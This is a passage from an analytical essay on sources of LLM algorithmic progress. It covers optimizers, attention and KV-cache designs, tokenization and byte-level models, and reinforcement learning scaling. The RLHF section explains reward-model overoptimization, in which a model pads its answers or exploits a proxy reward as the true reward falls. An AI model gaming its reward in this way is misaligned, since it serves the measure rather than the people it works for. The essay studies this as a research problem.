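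Nobody has published an equally careful comparison at the scale of current frontier models, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both train trillion-parameter models with Muon. They may value it for more than its effect on the loss. Sirovatka and colleagues point out that Muon tolerates larger batches, the groups of tokens processed before each update. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's batches reach 94.4 million tokens, so training on 33 trillion tokens takes about 350,000 updates. Halving the batch size would double the number of updates, and because they run one after another, extra chips would do little to shorten training. The Qwen team also found that its new architecture and Muon together allowed larger batches and a higher learning rate. At four times the best learning rate, the new recipe remained stable while the old one had frequent jumps in loss.

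An advantage in pretraining may not survive later training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares how much the best Muon and AdamW models at each size, from 30 to 600 million parameters, learned and forgot during fine-tuning. As the title indicates, which optimizer does better depends on how much data the model saw in pretraining. Developers now train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, so a comparison at that ratio could favour the wrong optimizer.

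### Why attention needs so much memory

Attention is where architecture has changed most since 2023, mainly because of the key-value cache. Attention normally runs in several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, so that one head can follow grammar while another tracks a name. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

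with the 2 there because the model stores both a key and a value. Take a model with 80 layers, 64 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. Each token adds 2.6 million bytes, and a text of 131,072 tokens, a few hundred pages, needs 344 GB for a single user. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model take only 140 GB at the same precision.

Noam Shazeer of Google proposed multi-query attention in 2019. It keeps the 64 separate queries but gives them all one shared key and value. This cuts the cache to a sixty-fourth but loses some quality. Grouped-query attention, which Joshua Ainslie and colleagues at Google published in 2023, is a compromise in which each key-value head serves a group of query heads. With eight groups, the example needs 43 GB. In the team's tests on an 11-billion-parameter model, grouped-query attention with eight groups saved nearly as much time as multi-query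 attention, with almost no loss of quality. Ordinary attention averaged 47.2 points and took 1.51 seconds per sample, multi-query attention averaged 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds, and grouped-query attention averaged 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds.

DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024. The model compresses the information for all the heads into one short vector, stores only that vector, and uses learned matrices to recover each head's keys and values from it. In DeepSeek-V3 the stored vector has 512 numbers, plus 64 for position. DeepSeek reported that latent attention scored better than ordinary attention in its own tests, perhaps because the heads keep different keys and values even though they share storage. Moonshot AI also uses latent attention, as does SK Telecom (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026).

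| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache for 131,072 tokens in 80 layers | Users who fit in 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 64 heads | 16,384 | 344 GB | 2 |
| Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | 2,048 | 43 GB | 23 |
| Latent, DeepSeek-V3's dimensions | 576 | 12 GB | 82 |
| Multi-query | 256 | 5.4 GB | 186 |

With all of these designs, the cache still grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and the model still has to score each new token against every earlier one. At a million tokens, even the grouped-query version needs about 340 GB of memory.

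### Sparse attention

Sparse attention reduces computation by letting each token attend to only a small part of the text. In DeepSeek's method, a small network called an indexer uses little compute to give every earlier token a rough score, then selects the highest-scoring ones. The model runs the full attention calculation on only those tokens. During training, the indexer learns to predict how much weight full attention would give each token.

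DeepSeek's cleanest test came in September 2025, when it added sparse attention to its V3.1 model and kept the rest of the training as similar as it could. Both versions scored 85.0 on MMLU-Pro, and each was slightly ahead on some other tests. DeepSeek also cut its prices by more than half.

*DeepSeek-V4* combines selection with compression, alternating between two kinds of layer. One kind merges every four tokens into one cache entry. A text of 1,048,576 tokens becomes 262,144 entries, and the indexer selects 1,024 of them (0.4%) for each new token. The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all 8,192 resulting entries. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

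DeepSeek puts the resulting cache at about 2% of the size under a common grouped-query design, and its published settings are consistent with that figure. An ordinary layer with eight key-value heads stores 4,096 bytes per token. A DeepSeek-V4 entry takes 576 bytes, because most of its 512 numbers occupy one byte instead of two, and a layer stores on average one entry for about every eight tokens. The average is therefore about 74 bytes per token, or 1.8% of the ordinary layer's storage, and the indexer's keys account for most of the remainder. For a 61-layer model at a million tokens, the cache shrinks from about 260 GB to about 5 GB.

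V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs at a million tokens, even though V3.2 already had latent and sparse attention. These figures don't measure quality. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most benchmarks as a base model, despite having fewer parameters, but DeepSeek also changed the optimizer, the residual stream and the training data. Raschka notes that the savings have a drawback, because the model can use older text only in compressed form. An exact figure in a contract, for example, may be lost when it is merged with the tokens around it.

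The indexer still compares each token with all earlier ones, so its work grows with the square of the context length. The Qwen team's version reduces this work by a constant factor because it averages the indexer's keys over small blocks of tokens and scores whole blocks. Unlike DeepSeek's compression, it then attends to the original tokens in the chosen blocks. At a million tokens, the Qwen team measured its attention as 7.6 times as fast as full attention while reading the input and 4.9 times as fast while generating. These figures cover only the attention calculation, so the speedup for the whole model is smaller.

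### Linear attention

With linear attention, each head replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size matrix that it updates after every token. In Kimi K3 this matrix is 128 by 128, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. It holds 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary head of the same width stores for 64 tokens. For longer texts, the matrix is smaller than the ordinary head's cache.

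Early versions simply added each new key and value to the matrix, so old and new information piled up. Gated DeltaNet, which the Qwen team uses, first looks up what the matrix already returns for the new key and writes only the correction:

S(t) = α·S(t−1) + β·k·(v − what α·S(t−1) returns for k)ᵀ

Here α between 0 and 1 makes old content fade, and β sets how strongly the model writes new content. Suppose the matrix returns 5 for a key and the text now supplies 8 for it. A matrix that only adds would return 13. With α = β = 1, Gated DeltaNet adds 3 and returns 8. Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention refines this by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates.

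A matrix of this size can keep at most 128 keys per head fully separate, so some facts in a long text must overlap. Developers therefore mix linear layers with fewer full-attention layers, which can look up any token exactly. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found that the median share of full-attention layers in seven 2026 models was a quarter. Kimi K3's model card lists 69 linear layers and 24 latent-attention layers, which is close to that share.

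That ratio has experimental support, at least for small models. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, cite a study of 72 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, in which three to six linear layers per full-attention layer were enough to match a transformer's recall of facts. They also ran their own experiment, switching off one type of layer in trained hybrids. Without its six full-attention layers, a small Qwen model fell from 49% to 21% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Without its 18 linear layers, it fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing. But removing the same number of layers at random lowered the average score about as much, so the experiment shows that the model relies on both types of layer but not what each type does.

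Developers report surprisingly good quality from hybrids. *Kimi Linear*, a 2025 report from Moonshot AI, claims to be the first fair comparison in which a hybrid beats full attention on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Its model has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. According to the report, the model needs up to 75% less cache and generates text up to six times as fast at a million tokens, but the gain in training compute is only about 1.16×.

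The Qwen team trained three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 480 billion tokens each. One had full attention in every layer. In the others, three out of every four layers used either Gated DeltaNet or a sliding window, which limits each token to attending to the 128 most recent tokens.

| Design | Average of nine benchmarks | MATH | MultiPL-E (code) | EvalPlus (code) |
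|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 49.87 | 49.40 | 39.73 | 51.01 |
| Sliding-window hybrid | 51.15 | 45.48 | 41.93 | 52.12 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 53.81 | 53.98 | 47.48 | 49.71 |

The more efficient Gated DeltaNet hybrid also looks better than full attention, beating it on eight of the nine benchmarks. However, the two code benchmarks gave opposite results, and each design was trained only once, so chance may have affected the scores. Most of the tasks are also short, which is where a fixed-size memory hurts performance least.

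MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention in most layers of its earlier models but went back to full attention for MiniMax-M2 in October 2025. Its hybrids had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but weaknesses in multi-step reasoning showed up only at larger scale. Kimi K3 is evidence that a hybrid can work at 2.8 trillion parameters, but nobody has trained a full-attention version, so we don't know whether it would have been better.

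### Is the architecture nearly exhausted?

There doesn't seem to be much left to gain in loss per operation. The best-controlled estimates of improvement are about 1.16× for Kimi Linear, 1.1× to 1.2× for Muon, and 1.2× for each doubling of the number of experts. Byrnes's suspicion that people quickly get close to the best achievable efficiency fits this pattern. So does a November 2026 research model in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which reuses the 48-layer backbone of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model with ordinary grouped-query attention. Its developers evidently thought that data and optimization offered more to study. Raschka also observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that most of K3's new components are more efficient versions of existing ones. The exception is attention residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers.

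Beren Millidge, who had credited most algorithmic progress to data, argued in August 2026 that the purpose of architecture changes is to remove limits on scale. On that view, we should expect them to improve loss only slightly, and loss is the wrong way to measure their value. DeepSeek similarly says that the compute ordinary attention needs grows quadratically with context length, which limits how far reasoning models can improve by thinking for longer, and that it built V4 to remove that limit.

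Developers' choices support Millidge. Moonshot AI found that doubling the attention heads in Kimi K2 from 64 to 128 would lower the loss by 0.5% to 1.2%, but would raise the computation for generating text by 83% at a length of 128,000 tokens. It kept 64 heads, and SK Telecom later did the same, citing Moonshot's findings. Both accepted a slightly higher loss to reduce the computation for long inputs, a choice that would look worse on a chart of loss against training compute.

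Training at very large scale evidently did not require newer architectures. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3.1, a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters and grouped-query attention, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is roughly four times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Llama's design is far more conventional. Newer architectures did make that scale affordable for developers with smaller budgets, and they made million-token inputs practical to serve.

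We could measure this contribution by fixing the budget in money or time instead of operations. The closest comparison to this is between Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a larger Qwen model. The Qwen team reports that Flash-Next, trained with about a ninth of the compute, beats the larger model on eight of fourteen benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the others. But the two models also differ in their training data, so we can't credit the whole ninefold reduction in compute to the architecture.

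Removing limits also has diminishing returns. If a quarter of the layers keep a full cache, replacing the rest with linear layers can save at most 75% of the cache, however good the linear layers become. DeepSeek's compression has already reduced a million-token cache to about 5 GB, while the same model's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. Shrinking the cache further would hardly matter to a developer serving one long conversation, though it would still help one serving hundreds at once. The indexer's computation grows quadratically with input length, so it will become a problem again if inputs grow to tens of millions of tokens.

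## Returns from changes to tokenization

The tokenizer determines how many positions a text occupies, so it affects how much compute attention and the rest of the model use. If one tokenizer averages four bytes per token and another five, the second produces a fifth fewer tokens on average for the same text. Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published as a compression method in 1994 and Rico Sennrich and colleagues adapted to machine translation in 2015.

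### Byte-pair encoding

BPE starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Suppose the text contains "the" six times, "then" three times and "hen" twice, which is 36 letters in all.

| Merge | Times the pair occurs | New token | Tokens in the text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| h + e | 11 | he | 25 |
| t + he | 9 | the | 16 |
| the + n | 3 | then | 13 |
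| he + n | 2 | hen | 11 |

The developer stops adding merges when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text. It would leave "ten" as three letters, because no merge joins t to e or e to n.

Enlarging a tokenizer's vocabulary brings diminishing returns because no merge can save more tokens than the one before it. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues measured this in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), using English text and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3. Tokens averaged 4.57 bytes with the full vocabulary and 3.71 with 90% of it disabled, so a tenfold larger vocabulary made tokens only 23% longer.

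Those longer tokens have two drawbacks. The first is that every vocabulary entry needs its own row in the embedding table, and the model must compute a score for every entry each time it predicts a token. In the smallest BPE model that Limisiewicz and colleagues specify, with 107 million parameters, the transformer layers do only 27% of the computation, and nearly all the rest goes into the vocabulary. In the largest, with 7 billion parameters, the layers do 93%. The second drawback is that the model has few chances during training to learn what rare entries mean.

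### How large the vocabulary should be

*Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) concluded that most developers used vocabularies that were too small. Its experiments, on models with 33 million to 3 billion parameters, suggested that the best vocabulary size grows with compute. It estimated that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of 32,000.

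Two years later, Limisiewicz and colleagues studied more than 1,300 models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The table gives the lowest loss, in bits per byte, that they reached at several training budgets. The last column is for the Byte Latent Transformer, which has no fixed tokenizer.

| Training compute | Single characters | BPE, a tenth of the vocabulary | BPE, full vocabulary | Byte Latent Transformer, 4 bytes per patch |
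|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.268 | 1.082 | 1.064 | 1.103 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.052 | 0.955 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| 10²¹ | 0.925 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.869 |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 0.903 | 0.847 | 0.848 | 0.848 |

A tenfold reduction in vocabulary size makes hardly any difference at the largest compute budget. At 10¹⁹ operations, a model with the reduced vocabulary would need about 1.3 times as much compute to match one with the full vocabulary. At 2 × 10²¹ operations, it is slightly ahead, by an amount equivalent to about 5% of the compute.

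The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different things. In the 2024 experiments, a larger vocabulary took compute away from the rest of the model. That hurts small models most, so the best vocabulary size grew with the model. Limisiewicz and colleagues kept the vocabulary's compute nearly constant and tested whether longer tokens help in themselves, which is more relevant to frontier models because their vocabulary uses little of the compute. They also gave every model the same number of bytes of context in testing. The earlier study matched the number of tokens, which favours longer tokens because they give the model more text before each prediction.

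They suspect that short tokens do better in large runs because the model then spends more computation on each stretch of text. It is unclear how far the trend continues. Their formula for the Byte Latent Transformer implies a best length of about 2.4 bytes at 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training run. Their formula for ordinary tokenizers gives about 0.9 bytes, which is impossible because a token can't be shorter than one byte.

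Developers don't agree on the direction either. OpenAI roughly doubled its vocabulary with GPT-4o. Anthropic moved to shorter tokens in Claude 4.7 and 4.8, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of language models. These Claude models' tokenizer averages 3.1 characters per token in English, compared with about 4.2 to 4.8 for the others compared, so the same English text takes at least a third more tokens. The change is consistent with a preference for shorter tokens at scale, but Anthropic may have had other reasons.

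Tokenizer choice also affects the usual rule of training on 20 tokens per parameter. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best amount of English text was about 60 bytes per parameter, regardless of how the tokenizer split it. That is 20 tokens per parameter at three bytes per token, but only 13 at 4.57 bytes. A developer who switches to longer tokens and keeps the old ratio will train a model that is too small on too much text.

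Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, avoided the extra computation of a large vocabulary by enlarging it only at the input. When the model reads "City" after "New York", it can also look up an embedding for the whole phrase, but it still chooses its output from ordinary tokens. Each lookup reads only a few rows of the embedding table, however large the table is. They report that loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the input vocabulary size, and that their model matched one twice its size with no additional computation.

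Because loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of entries, each added entry still helps less than the one before. The lower loss also may not make the model more capable, as the Qwen team found with its similar lookup table. The method is better described as a way to add memory using little compute than as an improvement in how text is split.

### The 1.68× estimate

The accounts of past progress give only one figure for tokenizers, a gain of 1.68×. Gundlach and colleagues took it from *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023), for which Ali, Fromm and colleagues built 24 tokenizers and trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model with each.

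One study estimated that training on German documents costs 68% more per word with a 100,000-token vocabulary built from English alone than with a 50,000-token vocabulary built from five European languages. It calculated the cost per word by multiplying the cost per token by the number of tokens per word, and the English tokenizer broke German words into many more pieces. On English documents, the difference in cost was marginal.

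In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects that this figure compares best practice with an "extraordinarily dumb idea". He is right that it doesn't measure ordinary progress in tokenizers. It also isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because it compares the compute needed to process the same words, not to reach the same loss. But Ali and colleagues say that developers had trained multilingual models with English-centred tokenizers, so the mistake did happen in practice. Those developers could have saved a lot of compute by switching.

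Byrnes compares the tokenizers of GPT-2 and nanochat, whose compression differs by 0–15%, depending on the text. In the most favourable case, where the better tokenizer produces 15% fewer tokens, seven years of changes would have reduced the compute for a pass over the same text by a factor of about 1.18.

Gundlach and colleagues call the 1.68× estimate highly uncertain and leave it out of their main reconstruction, but they include it, rounded to 1.6×, in their total of about 76× for small models. Without it, the total falls to about 47×, and the gap to the 22,000× they were trying to explain grows from about 290× to 460×. Removing the estimate strengthens their case that most of the gain came from changes whose benefits grow with compute.

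The accuracy results, like the cost results, suggest that BPE has little room left to improve for English prose. In tests by Ali and colleagues, English models with vocabularies of 33,000 to 100,000 tokens averaged 49.1% to 49.9% accuracy across 22 tasks. They trained each model only once, so chance alone might explain the spread.

Switching from characters to BPE gave a much larger gain. Based on interpolation in the table above, the character model trained with 10²⁰ operations needed about eight times as much compute as BPE to reach the same loss, and the one trained with 2 × 10²¹ needed about six times as much. Part of that gap is artificial because the character models had to score 148,000 possible characters at every step. Still, the gain from BPE shrinks as compute grows, unlike the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and this is one reason some researchers want to remove the tokenizer.

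### Models without a tokenizer

A model that reads raw bytes needs only 256 input symbols and can handle any language or misspelling. But English sequences are four or five times as long in bytes as in tokens, so the main designs group bytes inside the network.

The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, introduced at Meta, sets the groups by how predictable the text is. A small byte-level model first estimates the entropy of the next byte:

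H = −Σ p(b) · log₂ p(b), summed over all 256 bytes b

After "The capital of France is ", many letters are possible and H is high, so a new group of bytes, called a patch, begins. After "Pari", the next byte is almost certainly "s", so H is close to zero and the patch continues. A small encoder turns each patch into one vector, a large transformer processes the patches, and a small decoder predicts the individual bytes. Most of the computation therefore happens once per patch.

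The H-Net from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) has an encoder, main network and decoder similar to those of the Byte Latent Transformer, but it learns the boundaries with the rest of the model. It compares the encoder's output vectors for neighbouring bytes and starts a new chunk where they differ enough. Training can then move a boundary when that improves predictions, whereas the Byte Latent Transformer sets boundaries using a separate model that this training doesn't update.

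Pagnoni and colleagues reported that their design matched the performance of ordinary models at equal training compute, in tests of up to 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion bytes of training data. They also claimed that it scales better when inference compute is fixed, because longer patches allow a larger transformer. H-Net's developers reported that it outperformed a BPE transformer given the same compute and data.

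Later experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, whose team includes several of the original developers, are less favourable to the Byte Latent Transformer. In the table, it starts 3.7% behind full BPE and catches up only at the largest budget. The version they tested lacked the original's extra embeddings for short byte sequences, and this may have lowered its performance. Pairing longer patches with larger models also did badly in one comparison at equal training and inference compute. A 3.3-billion-parameter model with four-byte patches scored 70.6% on a test of common sense, while a 6.7-billion-parameter model with eight-byte patches scored 68.6%.

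Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained nearly ordinary transformers directly on bytes, without grouping them. Their byte models have a lower loss than subword models of the same size, but a higher loss at the same training compute. Much of the advantage at equal size appears to come from extra computation, since a byte model runs its layers about four times as often over the same text. When the researchers ran a subword model's layers four times for each token, most of the gap at equal size disappeared. The byte models also had two training aids that the subword models lacked.

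Their analysis suggests that a byte model rebuilds something like a tokenizer internally. When it copies a string of English words without spaces, its middle layers concentrate attention on a few positions near the ends of words. When the researchers averaged the bytes in each group and ran 7 of the 28 layers on the shortened sequence, without retraining, the model did almost as well as before. A subword model did much worse after the same change.

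*The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) also finds that the disadvantage of reading raw bytes shrinks at scale in models that predict text from left to right, but not in diffusion models, which fill in masked text. Ordinary language models that read bytes may therefore catch up with those that use tokens, but nothing here shows them performing clearly better at equal compute.

Converting an existing subword model to bytes avoids much of the expense of training a byte-level model from scratch. *Bolmo* (2025) describes open byte-level models with 1 and 7 billion parameters made this way, and claims that they equal or surpass leading subword models of the same size and run almost as fast. Conversion makes bytes more practical, but these results are weak evidence that bytes are better for pretraining, because the models inherited most of their knowledge from subword training.

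Frontier developers show little sign of adopting byte-level models. The tokenizer families in *M-GATE*, which include those of Anthropic, Google, Mistral and NVIDIA, all average more than three characters per token in English, so none works byte by byte. A developer has little reason to rebuild its training and serving software for a method that only matches BPE on average.

### Spelling, numbers and poorly served languages

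Tokenization matters more for some inputs than average scores show. A subword model receives "strawberry" as one or a few numbers and has to learn its spelling indirectly. On CUTE, a test of manipulating the letters and words in a text, Wang and colleagues found that their smallest byte model, with 200 million parameters, scored 99.2%. Subword models scored 69.9% at that size and 80.8% at 3 billion parameters, so a fifteenfold increase in size removed only about a third of the errors. A capable subword model can work around this weakness by spelling the word out in intermediate steps or writing a short program, so the practical gain from using bytes is smaller than the test suggests.

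Arithmetic depends on how the tokenizer groups digits. GPT-4's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 8765 + 4321 = 13086 becomes 876|5 + 432|1 = 130|86. The last group holds only units in the two numbers being added, but tens and units in the answer. Grouping from the right gives 8|765 + 4|321 = 13|086, and the columns line up. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic considerably better when commas forced this grouping. The improvement required no training, but it would barely change the average loss over web text.

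Better tokenization would most help languages with little text on the web. *M-GATE* reports that Khmer needs about 13 times as many tokens as English for similar text with the Mistral and NVIDIA tokenizers, while the highest ratio for Google's tokenizer is 3.4. When usage is priced per token, a Khmer speaker using the Mistral or NVIDIA tokenizer pays about 13 times as much as an English speaker for the same content and fits about a thirteenth as much into the context window.

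*The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that doubling the number of tokens per word would raise the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B from $105 million to $420 million. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all costs grow with the square of the text's length in tokens, but only the cost of computing attention scores does. The paper also links more tokens per word to lower accuracy in ten models, but notes that languages with poor tokenization tend to have less and worse training data.

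The evidence is mixed on whether giving these languages more of the vocabulary helps. Limisiewicz and colleagues offer some support for it. The same sentences take 2.6 times as many bytes in Hindi as in English, and the best patch length was 8.1 bytes in Hindi and 3.7 in English. By this standard, popular tokenizers produce tokens that are too short for Hindi and Vietnamese. But *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested shifting the tokenizer's training text towards languages with little data, and the models then predicted those languages worse. The damage was greater when training repeated the same text.

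Rare tokens may explain the conflict. A longer Hindi token needs its own embedding, and a model trained on little Hindi text sees that token too rarely to learn it. The Byte Latent Transformer has no such embeddings, because its encoder builds every patch from bytes that also occur elsewhere. If this explanation is right, learned patches could reduce the compute needed for poorly served languages without the loss in quality that came from giving them a larger share of the vocabulary. A direct test would be to train both kinds of model on the same mixture of languages and compare them on the languages with the least text.

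## Returns from reinforcement learning, from RLHF to verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the quality of whole answers, whereas changes to the tokenizer or attention layers affect how well it predicts text. Mowshowitz credits post-training and longer reasoning with nearly all of OpenAI's progress while its base models' loss stayed almost flat, and reinforcement learning is central to both. How much more reinforcement learning can add depends largely on where the reward comes from.

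### Rewards from human preferences

RLHF depends on a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It is usually a language model that outputs a single score r instead of text. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If the scores are 2 and 1, people should prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

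average r(y) − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. If each of those answers is 7.4 times as probable as before, the divergence is about 2. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

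Developers want the language model to stay close to its starting version because the reward model only approximates what people like. If people in the sample tended to choose longer answers, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and the language model will learn to pad its answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the truth. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then trained a language model against each proxy. The true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

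R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. By d = 7.4 it is back to zero, and the model is no better than before training.

Larger reward models raised the peak, but the formula's constants changed only roughly with the logarithm of reward model size. In these experiments, the KL penalty didn't raise the peak and had the same effect as stopping early. A larger language model started better but gained less from training, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. Some newer methods train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them.

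### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows with

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow. Allowing more divergence is useless unless the data supports it, and more data is useless if the model has to stay too close to its starting point.

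They tested the part about data using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for people and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, √ln M rose from 2.53 to 3.55, and the best true reward rose in step. Their formula implies that repeating this improvement would take about 1.2 billion comparisons, 4,000 times the 300,000 they used. A formula based on ln M fits nearly as well and implies 150 million comparisons, which would still cost $150 million at one dollar each.

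Companies may do somewhat better because they can collect new comparisons on the answers of each improved model, whereas the study used a fixed set of pairs. The researchers also mostly selected the best of many answers, did no reinforcement learning, and left tests with human preferences for later work.

RLHF contributed a lot despite its slow curve. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. But much of that gain came from turning a text predictor into an assistant, which developers now do routinely. RLHF is still useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, helpfulness and knowing when to refuse. Companies don't publish how much it adds to a current frontier model.

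### Rewards from automatic checks

In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model. Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and two of its final answers match the known solution. Those two attempts get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A widely used method called GRPO, which DeepSeek published in 2024, gives each attempt an advantage:

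advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

The correct attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. It also limits how much any one update can change a token's probability.

With this method, the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This happens in 92% of groups when the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, because all eight attempts fail, and just as often when it solves the problem 99% of the time, because all eight succeed.

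Automatic checks let developers train for much longer and improve the model further before the reward becomes misleading, because an answer that merely looks good earns no reward. But a check is still an imperfect measure, since wrong reasoning can produce the right number and a program can pass an incomplete set of tests yet fail on other inputs. The model also learns nothing from problems it never solves, and the method works only where developers can write a check.

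### The shape of the curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance improves with this kind of training. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve instead of the power law used for pretraining:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The paper reports a B of about 2 for its own recipe. At that value, the model has made 80% of its total gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times.

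In their largest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted results in the second half. The estimated ceiling for their recipe at this model size was an average pass rate of 61% on held-out problems, however much longer the model trained on the same problems.

They also tested which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model reach it sooner:

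| Change | Ceiling | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| More precise numbers in the final layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | Not improved |
| A newer loss function (CISPO instead of DAPO) | Much higher | Higher |
| Dropping problems the model solves at least 90% of the time | Higher | Wastes less compute |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
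| A larger, mixture-of-experts model | Much higher | Beats the 8-billion model with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating new answers while training continues | About the same | Much higher |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |

The ceiling in the first row has a mundane cause. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This mismatch distorts the training updates, and more precise arithmetic reduces it.

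However, the first three changes raised the ceiling when the researchers added them to a simpler recipe. Removing one choice at a time from the finished recipe hardly moved the ceiling and mainly affected efficiency. The choices evidently overlap, as the transformer refinements did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Model size and answer length look like more dependable ways to raise the ceiling. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) also concludes from these results that model size matters most.

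It is hard to tell from a short training run whether a ceiling is near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model in two runs, and fitted each run with both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both shapes fitted almost perfectly. When the researchers extended training to nearly twice the compute, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for maths.

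Evidence from frontier companies is thinner. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. That suggests Meta hadn't reached a plateau on its training tasks, but returns were still diminishing, because each equal gain requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. Scores on training tasks may also overstate progress on new ones.

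### Ord's cost argument

Toby Ord thinks these returns are too poor to sustain progress for long. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he begins with two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Both show scores on AIME, a difficult school maths competition, with compute on a logarithmic axis. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. At the rate for reinforcement learning, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate, showing the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of training compute, first for o1 and then for o3.

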